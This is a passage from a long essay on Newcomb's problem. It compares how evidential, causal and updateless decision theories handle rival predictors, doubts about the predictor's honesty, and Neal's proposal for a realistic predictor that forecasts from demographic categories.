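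Upsilon's game is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because it pays people for their behaviour in a different dilemma. But an unfair predictor can still cost someone $2 million, so a person choosing a disposition in advance needs some estimate of p and q.

According to cousin_it, we have only a "bead jar guess" for that. The phrase comes from Alicorn's LessWrong post *Bead Jar Guesses* (2009), in which Omega is about to draw a bead from an opaque jar and asks how likely it is to be red. You might answer one in twelve because English has twelve basic colour words, but that is a very flimsy reason. If somebody who had peeked into the jar told you that all the beads were red, you would immediately raise your estimate to about 99 per cent.

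### Deciding after Omega has appeared

Yudkowsky replied that he doesn't have to settle the matter in advance, because Omega lets him choose after they have met. By then he knows that Omega exists and has much better evidence about which sort of predictor he is facing. The Upsilons he hasn't met cancel out, because for every agent who does well with Upsilon there is another who does badly with an anti-Upsilon. He compared them to the gods of Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is so large. A weakness of that argument is that some other god might reward disbelief. He would do badly if he met Upsilon, but he doesn't expect to meet it. He also thought Omega was much more realistic than Upsilon, since he expected a future full of agents who predict one another well.

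That last remark is a reason to think p is larger than q. Someone deciding whether to deal with you, like the driver in Parfit's desert, usually wants to know how you would treat her, not how you would treat a third party. But a smuggler, for example, might hire only people who would keep their word to him and break it to a customs officer.

How good does the cancellation have to be? Let q′ be the chance of meeting an anti-Upsilon, who pays $2 million to people who would take one box both from anti-Upsilon and from Omega. The condition for one-boxing with Omega then becomes:

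p > 2.001 × (q − q′)

So the rivals' probabilities, q and q′, can differ by up to about half of p. If Upsilon is a thousand times as likely as Omega, q and q′ must agree to within one part in two thousand.

Nesov replied instead that cousin_it had changed the subject. The thought experiment contains no Upsilons, so its chooser doesn't need to worry about them. The argument works only in real life, where nobody can guarantee that there are none. cousin_it accepted this, but thought that self-described one-boxers should make the same distinction. That seems reasonable, because the usual story includes nothing about rivals. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the chooser trusts Omega because it has been right on all 100 observed occasions, which is good evidence about Omega but doesn't bear on whether Upsilon exists.

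Yudkowsky's reply works for any theory that evaluates acts given what the agent has learned. An EDT agent facing Omega needs to know how likely the box is to be full given each choice, but she doesn't need to know q. Neither does a TDT agent.

UDT is different because it compares mappings from observations to actions using the probabilities the agent had before she observed anything. She can still respond to Omega's arrival, since a mapping can include "take one box if Omega appears", but she can't use the arrival to raise p when she compares mappings. Nesov therefore asked Yudkowsky in what sense he could update at all, since updating is part of carrying out a plan, not choosing one. cousin_it asked whether Yudkowsky's theory required a specific prior, meaning specific starting probabilities.

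Suppose that an agent's prior gives Omega one chance in a billion and Upsilon one in a hundred million. Omega then appears with a perfect record, and she becomes almost certain that this is Omega, whether she follows EDT or UDT. Under EDT, she takes one box. Under UDT, she takes both, because a policy of taking one box here would lose her the $2 million if Upsilon existed, which her prior made ten times as likely. More evidence that this is Omega would not change her choice under UDT, since Upsilon can predict what she would do on seeing it.

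Nesov accepted the consequence. He said that to put a UDT agent in the thought experiment's situation, Omega would have to convince her that Upsilon could not exist, or at least that Upsilon appears in very few of the possible worlds she cares about. Evidence that Upsilon is absent from this world would not be enough. cousin_it thought this was a lot to ask of Omega. It also makes bead jar guesses much more dangerous than they are in Alicorn's example, where the guess of one in twelve does little harm because the first real evidence replaces it. A UDT agent's guess about Upsilon keeps its influence however much she learns.

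### No-mega

One-boxers can avoid the difficulty in Newcomb's problem by following EDT or TDT instead of UDT. In other cases, the argument for the unusual choice depends on evaluating it from before the observation. Nesov's March 2009 LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging* describes one such case. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. Before the toss, being a payer had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. Now paying only costs you $100. CDT and EDT recommend refusing, and UDT recommends paying if its prior contains only Omega.

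A commenter called Caspian responded with No-mega, who describes Omega's game to you and predicts what you would have done if Omega had asked you for the money. No-mega gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid, and doesn't ask you to choose anything. Caspian then imagined a magic box from which either No-mega or Omega will emerge, and asked what you should commit to before opening it. If the chance of No-mega is n, a payer expects (1 − n) × $4,950 and a refuser expects n × $10,000. Committing to pay is better only if n is below about 0.33. (Another commenter got 9/29, or 0.31, by accidentally treating the $100 as $1,000.)

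Yudkowsky replied that it depends on what No-mega is predicting. Someone who has never heard of No-mega has no reason to refuse to pay Omega, so he would collect No-mega's $10,000 only if No-mega predicted what he would do if he knew about it. This explains why someone who pays without knowing about No-mega isn't being foolish, but the person in front of the magic box has heard of both and still has to estimate n.

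Other commenters tried to show that n hardly matters. One argued that you are much more likely to meet Omega alone than to meet Omega while No-mega is secretly watching, and that "Metanomega", who pays only those who would have paid Omega, is as likely to be watching as No-mega is. The first argument counts only worlds in which Omega appears, which a participant later conceded was a mistake. No-mega acts on a prediction of how you would treat Omega, so it can act even in worlds where Omega never appears. The Metanomega argument is better, if the two really are equally likely.

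In June 2010, cousin_it discussed this problem. According to cousin_it, Nesov had admitted that he didn't know what he would do if he faced his own thought experiment in real life, because he didn't know whether Omegas outnumber No-megas.

### Whether simplicity balances the rivals

Another user, Nisan, tried to prove that they cancel. The argument uses the *universal prior*, which gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can describe, halving the weight for each extra bit. Any predictor that does one thing if it expects you to pay Omega and another if it expects you to refuse has a dual that swaps the two responses. Their descriptions are almost the same length, so the two predictors are about equally likely, and whatever you stand to gain from one by being a payer you stand to lose from the other.

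This would cancel Omega as well, but Nisan argued that Omega is an exception. Omega's dual would be lying, because it would introduce itself as Omega and explain Omega's rules but then reward refusers, and in the story we know that we can trust Omega. cousin_it objected that if dishonest predictors get less weight, other pairs will stop balancing too, since some dishonest predictors have honest duals. Nisan then proposed that in a world where every predictor is honest, a dual should reverse the announcement as well as the behaviour, so Omega's dual would announce that it rewards refusers. You could refuse that dual and still pay Omega, so it gives you no reason to treat Omega differently. They continued by email, and neither persuaded the other.

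The universal prior does help against Upsilon. The threshold in this case is a factor of about two, or one bit of program length. A description of Upsilon has to include a description of Omega's game, so it should be much more than one bit longer than Omega's.

The argument has a gap as a general proof of balance, though, because "almost the same length" is not close enough. If a predictor's dual takes two more bits to describe, the dual gets only a quarter of the predictor's weight, and three-quarters of the effect remains. The number of extra bits also depends on the programming language, and UDT doesn't determine which language to use. Large prizes make this worse. 10¹⁰⁰ takes only a few characters to write, so a predictor who offers that many dollars loses little weight for its complexity, and even a slight imbalance between it and its dual could outweigh everything Omega offers. Nisan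 was also uneasy about this, and admitted having no proof that such tiny probabilities don't dominate when the stakes are high.

In *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, a more recent LessWrong post, the balance is exact and counts against one-boxing. Omega picks a program at random from a huge set and runs it to decide whether to fill the opaque box. The player is also a program from the set. It receives as input its own number and the number of the program Omega picked, while the program Omega runs receives its own number twice. If the player's two numbers are equal, Omega has run the player's code on the same input, so it seems the player should take one box.

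But suppose a programmer has to write the player in advance. For simplicity, the set contains only two programs. Matcher takes one box when the numbers are equal and both boxes otherwise, and Grabber always takes both.

| | Omega picks Matcher (box full) | Omega picks Grabber (box empty) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player is Matcher | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Player is Grabber | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $501,000 |

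The programmer should submit Grabber. As commenters explained, every program in the full set has an "evil twin" that does the opposite on equal numbers, and Omega is just as likely to pick the twin. Writing a one-boxer doesn't add one-boxers to the set, so its only effect is to give up $1,000 when the numbers match. With a huge set they almost never match, and one reader complained that the puzzle is about an unimaginably small sum. Even so, the case shows that symmetry among predictors doesn't automatically favour one-boxers, who also need a reason why the Predictor they care about has no equally likely twin.

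### Who needs to know what

A shortage of evidence about predictors is a problem for every theory. Suppose that a chooser can't tell whether she is facing the usual Predictor or an *anti-predictor*, which fills the opaque box for people it expects to take both. If neither ever errs, EDT recommends one-boxing when the probability that she is facing the usual Predictor is above 0.5005, the same threshold as for the Predictor's accuracy in the standard problem. A follower of CDT doesn't need that probability once the boxes are in front of her. But if she can bind herself beforehand, she has to consider which predictor she is more likely to meet, just as a UDT agent does.

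Evidence can reduce this kind of uncertainty. If 100 players have found what the usual Predictor would have left them, and the chooser can trust the record, she can nearly rule out an anti-predictor. Only theories that choose policies in advance have the further problem of giving weight to predictors the evidence has already ruled out. In a discussion of Kosoy's anti-Newcomb problem, one commenter said he had no idea how anyone could determine such a prior in practice, and thought it a great advantage of CDT that its followers can ignore possibilities they have ruled out. Another replied that CDT only hides the difficulty, because its followers act as if they had always been sure which problem they would face, and they lose money whenever a predictor rewards a policy they would have had to adopt earlier.

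Both have a point, but the first commenter's complaint affects how we can use Newcomb's problem as a test. A description of what the chooser knows when she sees the boxes is enough to work out what EDT and CDT recommend, but for UDT we also need the probabilities she started with. Writers who report that UDT one-boxes usually assume, without saying so, that she was certain from the start that she would meet Omega and nobody else.

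## Whether the predictor's word can be believed

The chooser in Newcomb's problem usually learns the rules from the Predictor, so she has to trust that the forecast already exists, that the contents of the opaque box depend on it, that the record of past successes is real, and that the Predictor has no other aim. She can't check any of this by looking at the two boxes. Many versions stipulate it, as *Counterfactual Mugging* does by making Omega "absolutely honest and trustworthy". Neal instead wants the participants to have evidence so strong that they ignore the possibility of being mistaken about the set-up. Some doubts about the set-up leave the theories' advice unchanged, while others make EDT and CDT agree.

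### An announcement that is sometimes false

The simulated player in drnickbone's first case heard an announcement that was false at the time. *Omega lies*, a forum post, finds the same flaw in the usual Newcomb story. If Omega forecasts by simulating the chooser, Omega tells the simulated chooser that it has already decided, although it is running the simulation in order to decide. The post says something similar happens in the counterfactual mugging whenever the coin lands heads. Omega needs to know what you would do on tails, so it tells a simulation of you that the coin landed tails.

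One commenter defended Omega by saying that the simulated coin did land tails, so Omega was talking about a different coin. This defense works less well for Newcomb's problem, because Omega would already need a forecast of the simulated chooser's decision to make the announcement true inside the simulation. If it got that forecast from another simulation, the same difficulty would arise there.

The real chooser believes the announcement because Omega never lies. But if Omega simulates each player once, half of those who hear the announcement hear something false, and if the simulation is perfect, she cannot tell which half she is in.

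Another commenter suggested two repairs. One is for Omega to forecast without simulating anyone, so that nobody hears a false announcement. A programmer can similarly see that a program will output 42 after a long and pointless calculation without doing the calculation. The post objects that Omega would still be estimating how the chooser would react to a false announcement. But in the situation Omega is considering, the box is already full or empty, so the announcement would be true there. The repair does restrict how Omega can work, and some commenters doubted that anyone could perfectly forecast such a complicated decision without running something equivalent to the relevant parts of the chooser's mind. A Predictor with an accuracy of 0.9 might not need to, and EDT and CDT already disagree at that accuracy.

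The other repair changes the announcement so that it is true whoever hears it. Omega tells every listener that either she is the simulation, or she is real and Omega has already predicted her response. The change makes no difference to an EDT agent who cares only about what the real player wins, because one-boxing is still just as good a sign that the real box is full. But it matters for CDT, because the chooser can no longer be sure that her decision comes too late to affect what is in the box.

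The new announcement may also change what she wants. If she values simulated money as much as real money, the payoffs are different. A commenter proposed stipulating that the simulated player receives nothing, which would solve that problem. But as someone else pointed out, a person who thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of being switched off as soon as she answers may care more about that than about a million dollars.

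### How much doubt one-boxing survives

Now suppose that the chooser doubts the whole story. Let t be the probability she gives to the set-up being genuine, with a Predictor of accuracy R. Otherwise, with probability 1 − t, somebody has filled the opaque box or left it empty without considering what she would do. Let f be the chance that the box is full in that case. EDT's values are then:

V(one-box) = [t × R + (1 − t) × f] × $1,000,000

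V(two-box) = [t × (1 − R) + (1 − t) × f] × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The term containing f is the same in both lines, so it cancels when we compare them. EDT recommends one-boxing if:

t > 0.001 / (2R − 1)

| Accuracy if the set-up is genuine (R) | EDT one-boxes if t is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 800 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.51 | 1 in 20 |

These probabilities are very small. John Q (2016), in *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory*, begins by asking how likely it is that such a being exists, and treats a probability of 1 in 10 as high enough to make the response obvious. At R = 0.9, once the boxes are on the table, EDT needs a probability of only 1 in 800 to recommend one-boxing.

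Suppose the chooser is 99 per cent sure that the offer is a fraud and the opaque box is empty. With R at 0.9, one-boxing is worth $9,000 and two-boxing $2,000, so EDT recommends leaving $1,000 that she can see for a 0.9 per cent chance of a million. This can seem reckless, and many people would refuse, but they might also refuse to pay $1,000 for a lottery ticket with those odds. The threshold for t is low because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. If it were only ten times the small one, t would have to be above 12.5 per cent for EDT to favour one-boxing.

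The formula assumes that her choice is no evidence about whether the set-up is genuine, and that if the set-up is not genuine, the contents have nothing to do with her choice. Suspicions about the Predictor's aims can therefore weaken the case for one-boxing more than suspicions about its competence. If she thinks she might face an equally accurate anti-predictor, who rewards two-boxers, she has to subtract the probability of that from t before comparing t with the threshold.

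### Doubts that change the causal advice

A follower of CDT takes both boxes whether the Predictor is genuine or somebody filled the box at random. She might change her mind if she suspected that the contents still depend on what she does, for example through a hidden trapdoor like the one in Mackie's catalogue. Neal cites a 2004 discussion by McKay, who wondered whether someone in an apparent Newcomb problem might have reason to think she could influence the Predictor's seemingly past action. McKay thought backward causation raised too many new problems, and considered the possibility of cheating instead.

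Let c be the probability that the contents will follow her choice. If they will, one-boxing pays $999,000 more than two-boxing. If they won't, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing if:

c × $999,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000

This simplifies to c > 0.001. *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test* reports that the philosopher Dilip Ninan reached about the same figure in 2006. Ninan favours two-boxing and uses the result to explain why one-boxing is tempting. On his account, when we imagine facing the boxes, we cannot fully believe that our choice has no effect on the contents, and even a slight suspicion that it does makes one-boxing look sensible.

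Doubt about the Predictor's honesty is a bigger problem for the test than doubt about its skill. A real person offered a million dollars in a box by a stranger would surely put the chance of a trick above one in a thousand. Some tricks would make the box's contents depend on her choice. If she gives those tricks a total probability above 0.1 per cent, CDT joins EDT in recommending one box, so the case no longer distinguishes the theories. Neal's request that participants ignore the possibility of being mistaken therefore matters much more for CDT than for EDT.

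Lowering the large prize to $10,000 helps, because CDT then recommends one-boxing only if c is above 10 per cent. Someone who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of such a trick, and otherwise trusts the Predictor to be 90 per cent accurate, again gets conflicting advice.

Doubts about timing can have the same effect as doubts about cheating. In Gardner's column, Nozick described readers whose choice depended on whether the Being made its prediction after they had begun to think about the problem. They would take both boxes if it predicted earlier, but if it predicted after that point, they would try hard to settle on one. Some of them hoped to switch to both at the last minute, which Nozick thought gave the Being too little credit.

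*The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom 2001) builds a case from this kind of uncertainty. The Predictor may have already predicted the choice and either filled box B or left it empty accordingly. Or it may be waiting to see which boxes the chooser takes, and will then put a million dollars in B only if she takes just that box. Each happens about half the time. A Metapredictor, with an excellent record of predicting both the Predictor and the chooser, tells her that either she will take both boxes and the Predictor will act after her choice, or she will take only B and the Predictor has already acted.

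| What she expects to do | What she should infer | What CDT then recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | The Predictor is waiting, so her choice will determine the contents | Take only B |
| Take only B | The Predictor has already moved, so her choice cannot affect the contents | Take both boxes |

Bostrom says a naive non-causal theorist simply takes box B and leaves with the million. A causal theorist struggles to decide, because each preliminary decision gives her a reason to reverse it.

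The calculation about cheating also applies here, with c as the probability that the Predictor is waiting. Without the Metapredictor, c is about 0.5, so CDT firmly recommends one box. If the agent is certain that the Metapredictor is right, c equals her probability of taking both boxes. CDT then recommends one box unless she is more than 99.9 per cent sure that she will take one, in which case it recommends both. If she deliberated as in Skyrms's model, she would settle at 99.9 per cent confidence in one-boxing.

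The circle also depends on almost complete trust in the Metapredictor. Suppose its statement has a 1 per cent chance of being false, whatever she does. Even if she is certain that she will take only B, she must then think there is a 1 per cent chance that the Predictor is still waiting. That is ten times the 0.1 per cent threshold, so CDT recommends one box whatever she expects to do, and she has no reason to reverse her decision. An "excellent track record" creates the difficulty only if it justifies more than 99.9 per cent confidence.

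### What could convince a real chooser

Some critics think no evidence could justify trusting the predictor. *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) argues that anyone who believes she is in Newcomb's problem has made a mistake and should revise her beliefs. It uses a version by Terence Horgan, in which the chooser knows, without any evidence about which act she will perform, that her act will probably match the forecast. thiagovscoelho thinks she could know that they will match only by knowing both the forecast and the act, or by knowing of a mechanism that connects them. If the mechanism settles her act regardless of her deliberation, she has nothing to decide, but if it leaves her deliberation open, she cannot know in advance that the forecast will match.

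People can know that two things will match without knowing what either one is. Someone about to do a long multiplication can be confident that her answer will match the one at the back of the textbook before she knows either number. Her calculation still determines what she writes. A predictor would need a different kind of connection with her reasoning, but she could have good evidence of that connection without knowing how it works.

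A track record is the obvious evidence, and it can overcome extreme scepticism about the Predictor's skill. Suppose the chooser starts out thinking there is a one-in-a-million chance that the Predictor is genuine, with R at 0.9, and that otherwise somebody fills the box by tossing a coin. She then watches 20 players, and the contents match the choice every time. The chance of this is about one in a million with a coin and 12 per cent with a genuine Predictor. Her probability that the Predictor is genuine therefore rises to about 11 per cent, far above EDT's threshold of one in 800.

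The same record is even better evidence of cheating. If she also gave one chance in a million to a trapdoor that always works, she should now think that a trapdoor is about 48 per cent likely and a genuine Predictor only 6 per cent. CDT would then recommend one-boxing. Paradoxically, a few failures would make the official story easier to believe, because a trapdoor that always works would never let a player leave with $1,001,000. (A clever cheat could of course fail on purpose now and then.)

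To rule out cheating, the chooser needs evidence about the box itself. Nozick imagined that its far side is transparent and that somebody has been staring into it for a week before the choice. A commenter on *Omega lies* suggested that a trusted friend could write down the contents before the chooser decides and show her the notes afterwards. Because she sees the notes only after deciding, they would be more useful to later players. If the contents never changed in earlier games, a later player has good reason to think that nobody will change them in hers.

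The player may also want to know what the Predictor bases its prediction on. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) gives its own account of how a player should evaluate what would happen if she chose differently. It proves that, on this account, she should prefer one box if she believes the Predictor's additional data make it nearly omniscient about her decision, and both boxes if she doesn't expect the data to reduce the Predictor's uncertainty enough.

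Real people sometimes require much less evidence than this. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports online experiments with 1,305 people. In the main task, a visible box held $1 and an opaque box held $3 or nothing, supposedly depending on an AI's prediction. Participants received no information about the AI's accuracy, and no AI actually predicted anything. In one experiment, the opaque box was always full. Of the 100 people who thought an AI had predicted their choice, 41 took only the opaque box and gave up the visible dollar, compared with 26 of the 100 who thought a random wheel had decided.

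Another experiment added a chatbot that asked participants about themselves. It was instructed to make them feel "Predicted" and to finish by claiming to know what they would do next. The chatbot had no detectable effect. Of the participants who talked to it, 42 per cent took one box, compared with 45 per cent of those who had only been told about an AI. On average, both groups expected the AI to be right about 62 or 63 per cent of the time.

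With these stakes, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the accuracy is above two-thirds, so the average participant's belief would not have justified it. CDT recommends it only if the probability of cheating is above one-third. Some participants may have trusted the AI more than average, but Naito and Shirado found that one-boxers and two-boxers had similar beliefs about its accuracy overall. Many people apparently one-boxed even though neither theory would recommend it given their beliefs.

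Experience did not reliably correct participants' beliefs about the predictor. In a five-round experiment, the supposed AI always forecast two-boxing for 101 of the participants, who saw the result after each round. By the last round only 30.6 per cent of them took one box, so the forecast was right about the other 69.4 per cent. It had looked more accurate over time because more participants were taking both boxes.

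A computer program might check more than a person can. If it could read both its own code and the Predictor's, it could work out whether the forecast would match its choice and whether anything could alter the contents afterwards. But it would still have to trust that this code was actually in use, and whoever runs the program may control everything it reads. That person could also restart it and present the same choice thousands of times with no money at stake. A program that knows this has good reason to set t low. Under EDT with R at 0.9, though, it should still take one box unless t is below one in 800.

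## The case for real, fallible predictors

In 2018 the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez challenged anyone who takes Newcomb's problem seriously to describe one believable case in full. According to Neal, Bermúdez also wanted "a convincing explanation of how and why a rational decision-maker" could have the probabilities the case requires. He had examined the real-life situations other philosophers had proposed and concluded that none was a Newcomb problem. Ahmed, who had called the problem science fiction, also thought that no real person would ever face it.

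In August 2026 Neal responded to the challenge by describing a Predictor that needs statistics about which kinds of people take one box, along with "ample funds and flexible ethical principles". It does not need supernatural powers or future technology.

### Forecasting from categories

Groups of people differ on average in almost everything. Neal expects philosophy students to differ from the general public in how much they like popcorn and how well they play backgammon, and it would be a coincidence if they took one box exactly as often as everyone else. A Predictor can therefore sort people into categories and find out what people in each category usually do.

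A broad category such as "philosophy student" will contain plenty of both one-boxers and two-boxers, so the Predictor combines several traits. One of Neal's categories is people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 centimetres tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Four yes-or-no traits like these give 16 categories. The traits don't have to influence the choice. Height might help the prediction only because shorter people are more often women, who may choose differently from men on average.

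Neal works through an example with two categories, one containing 80 per cent of the players and the other 20 per cent. One-boxing is rare in the large category and slightly more common than two-boxing in the small one. For 1,000 players, the figures are:

| | Large category | Small category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 40 (5%) | 110 (55%) | 150 |
| Take both boxes | 760 (95%) | 90 (45%) | 850 |
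| All players | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The obvious method is to forecast whatever most people in a category do. The Predictor is then right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers, or 73.3 per cent, and about 760 of the 850 two-boxers, or 89.4 per cent. But Neal's conditions for a proper Newcomb problem require the same accuracy for both kinds of player. The Predictor can achieve this by randomising some of its forecasts. It forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the small category, and also for 13.9 per cent of the large category, picked at random:

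Accuracy for one-boxers = (110 + 0.139 × 40) / 150 = 0.770

Accuracy for two-boxers = (0.861 × 760) / 850 = 0.770

This is the highest equal accuracy possible with these two categories. The Predictor's overall accuracy falls from 87 per cent to about 77 per cent, because it predicts about six more one-boxers correctly but about 106 more two-boxers incorrectly. Even so, 0.770 is far above EDT's threshold of 0.5005. If a player can apply this figure to herself, one-boxing is worth $770,000 to her by EDT's standard and two-boxing $231,000, while CDT still recommends two-boxing.

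Running the game would cost more than $311 million for every 1,000 players, because the Predictor would put $1 million in the opaque box for about 311 of them, and every player takes that box.

### Starting without a record

To use this method, the Predictor must know how often people in each category take one box. It can't rely on asking them what they would do, because people often act differently when the money is real. It has to watch people who believe they are facing a skilled Predictor, before it has the data to be one. Neal's solution is for it to lie:

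1. Pick an accuracy, say 0.7, and convince a sample of people that the Predictor has achieved it. For example, bribe others to pose as former players and testify that it predicted them correctly.
2. Record what the people in each category do.
3. Check whether a Predictor with these figures could reach an accuracy of 0.7 for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. If not, recruit new people, tell them a lower figure and try again.
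4. When the announced accuracy is one that the Predictor can achieve, start making real predictions.

The repetition is necessary because people may choose differently when they hear a different figure. The announced and achievable figures might never match at a useful level. If people hear 0.7, the Predictor might achieve only 0.65; if they hear 0.65, it might achieve only 0.6, and so on down to 0.5. Neal thinks this unlikely. People may take both boxes more often when they think the Predictor is weaker, but he sees little reason for them to become harder to predict.

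The Predictor may also have to show faked records to the first players in the real game. But those players' results are genuine, so the Predictor can show them to later players, who then have a true belief about its accuracy, based on true evidence.

This deception is awkward because Bermúdez asked how a *rational* chooser could have the required probabilities, and a later player who learns how the project began has reason to wonder whether the evidence is still fake. EDT can recommend one-boxing even if she has a lot of doubt about the Predictor's skill. But people who bribe witnesses might also tamper with the boxes. Even a slight suspicion of tampering can make CDT recommend one-boxing too, so the player would need an auditor she trusts.

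A slower procedure might avoid the lies. The organisers could first tell people truthfully that a coin toss decides what is in the box. Some would still one-box, as some of Naito and Shirado's participants did when they thought a random wheel had decided. The organisers could look for patterns in those choices, build a prediction method from them, and truthfully tell the next group how well it would have predicted the first group's choices. They could repeat this with later groups, though the accuracy might not improve.

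If the Predictor used twenty traits, there would be more than a million categories, and measuring each one separately would take hundreds of millions of players. Neal suggests instead a model that assumes the traits and the choice are related only in pairs, which needs 231 numbers rather than about two million. The Predictor could then group people by their estimated chance of one-boxing (below 10 per cent, 10 to 20 per cent, and so on) and measure the actual rate in each group with new players. The measured rates would be sound even if the model's assumption was wrong.

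### What a player should believe

A player who knew both that she was in the small category and how the Predictor treats that category would know that her box was full, so the figure of 0.770 would be no use to her.

Neal shows that the figure does apply to her if she doesn't know her category, even if everything else about the method is public. Suppose she has read the table above and knows about the 13.9 per cent. Before choosing, she thinks she has a 20 per cent chance of being in the small category. Her choice is evidence about this. Of the 150 people who one-box, 110 are in the small category, so if she one-boxes she should raise that chance to 73.3 per cent. If she two-boxes, she should lower it to 90/850, or 10.6 per cent. The chance that her box is full is therefore:

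If she one-boxes: 0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770

If she two-boxes: 0.106 × 1 + 0.894 × 0.139 = 0.230

EDT uses these same figures. The calculation also answers Bermúdez's "how and why" by showing how a choice can be evidence about a box it does not affect. The agent learns from her choice what sort of person she is, which the Predictor already knew. People know their own age and height, but the Predictor could instead use brain volume or gene variants, which most people don't know.

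If she does know her category, there must be something else she doesn't know, such as how often people in it take one box. Neal has her start with a spread of possible one-boxing rates for each category, discard the combinations that would make the Predictor's accuracy impossible, and treat her own choice as one more observation. As Neal's figures for large and small categories showed, knowing her category then makes only a modest difference.

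The difference can be much bigger if she has definite opinions about the categories. In Neal's most extreme example, where the Predictor is 70 per cent accurate, a player in a category containing a fifth of the population should think the forecast is 76.9 per cent likely to be right if she one-boxes, but only 28.7 per cent likely if she two-boxes. Neal considers this a failure of his conditions. But the box is then 76.9 per cent likely to be full if she one-boxes and 71.3 per cent likely if she two-boxes, a gap of 5.6 percentage points. EDT needs a gap of only 0.1 percentage points to recommend one-boxing, so the theories conflict even here.

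Private knowledge is harder to handle. A player may think that her childhood in a fringe religion made her reason differently from most people. Or she may think of a clever, unusual argument for two-boxing and doubt that a Predictor who knows only her category could have foreseen it. Neal suggests using narrow categories, because a trait that is unusual in general may be common within one of them. He accepts that only an experiment could show whether real players would satisfy the condition, and that probably nobody will ever run one. But he claims that we can easily imagine a Newcomb problem with nothing fantastic in it.

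This is a good answer to Bermúdez, who asked for a full description, not a demonstration. It also shows that Ahmed was wrong to call the situation science-fictional, though he may still be right that nobody will ever face it. The main drawback is that the player must lack certain knowledge. If she knew herself and the statistics well enough, the theories would not disagree about her choice.

### One forecast for everyone

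Neal also describes a simpler case, the *impersonal Newcomb problem*, in which the Predictor finds out what share of people in the relevant population take one box and makes the same forecast for all of them, without examining the individual player. It fills every opaque box if most people one-box, and none if most people two-box. A trusted friend tells the players that the share of one-boxers is either 70 per cent or 30 per cent, but doesn't say which.

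Suppose that a player initially thinks the two figures are equally likely and that she is a typical member of the population. If she one-boxes, she should conclude that the share is probably 70 per cent:

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

By the same reasoning, if she two-boxes, she should think there is a 70 per cent chance that the opaque box is empty. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing by a wide margin, and CDT recommends two-boxing. The Predictor is right about everyone who makes one choice and wrong about everyone who makes the other. It therefore lacks the equal accuracy that Neal requires in the standard problem, but each player still has exactly the beliefs that the standard problem requires.

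Neal introduces this case to persuade people to two-box. He thinks it makes it easier to see that a player gains nothing by leaving the $1,000, since the Predictor never considered her individually. That argument is about which theory is right, and a follower of EDT can resist it. The case also helps show whether such situations can exist, because it requires much less of the Predictor than the original does. But it requires more of the player, who has to see herself as typical of a population she knows she belongs to. The Predictor could make this easier by excluding unusual people and not telling players exactly whom it sampled.

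### Shafir and Tversky's experiment

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky came closest to staging a prediction from categories, in an experiment published in 1992. As Neal describes it, 40 participants spent about 40 minutes answering several dozen questions, mostly on versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the final question, they read that a program recently developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their next choice. They could take Box B alone, which might hold 250 points, or together with Box A, which held 20.

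The participants also read that 92 per cent of people who had chosen only Box B had found the points in it, compared with 17 per cent of those who had chosen both. On these figures, the expected value under EDT is 230 points for one-boxing and 62.5 for two-boxing. Sixty-five per cent of the participants took one box and 35 per cent took both.

The program that participants were told about did not exist. But Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. With 20 and 250 points at stake, EDT recommends one-boxing if the accuracy is above 54 per cent, so it would do so even with this rule. Neal warns that the figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky tested the rule on the same 40 people they had used to choose it. But he thinks the kind of search he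 describes might have found a rule as accurate as the program was said to be.

Neal does not count the experiment as a true Newcomb problem. The predictor's accuracy differed slightly between one-boxers and two-boxers, which he considers a minor fault. The predictor's record was also false, although the participants seem to have believed it. More seriously, the points were worth about a dollar, so participants may have cared about something other than the money, and they had little reason to question the record or think for long. We also don't know whether they thought the record applied to people like themselves.

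Ahmed raised a different objection, a version of the tickle defence. He suggested that the participants thought the program had detected their initial inclinations, which they could notice for themselves. Neal agrees that EDT would recommend two-boxing if they thought this, but sees little reason to believe they did.

The rest of the experiment suggests another explanation for the one-boxing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma questions, some people cooperated when they didn't know the other player's choice, although they would have defected if they had known it, whatever it was. Shafir and Tversky speculated that some people one-box for the same reason. If so, the 65 per cent figure is evidence of how people handle uncertainty, and perhaps not much evidence of whether they accept EDT. The experiment still shows that ordinary people can understand the problem and answer it within minutes, which is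 hard to reconcile with Maitzen and Wilson's claim that nobody can understand it.

### Whether everyday life is full of such cases

Some writers think nobody needs to build a Predictor, because people already predict each other. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), most real decisions involving other people are Newcomb-like. We pick up signals that others give off unintentionally, use them to judge how those people make decisions, and base our own choices on that judgment.

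People do forecast one another. A shopkeeper judges whether she can leave a customer alone with the till, and a landlord judges whether an applicant will pay the rent. But EDT and CDT usually agree in these cases, often because the parties will meet again or word gets around. A tenant who doesn't pay will find it harder to rent another flat, so paying has good causal effects and CDT can recommend it too. This is why Neal requires that only one game matter to the player.

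The timing of the prediction also matters. If the shopkeeper watches the customer's face while he makes up his mind, his sincere decision to be honest may reassure her. His decision then causes her forecast, and CDT takes that into account. In the standard problem, the Predictor makes its prediction before the chooser's final deliberation begins.

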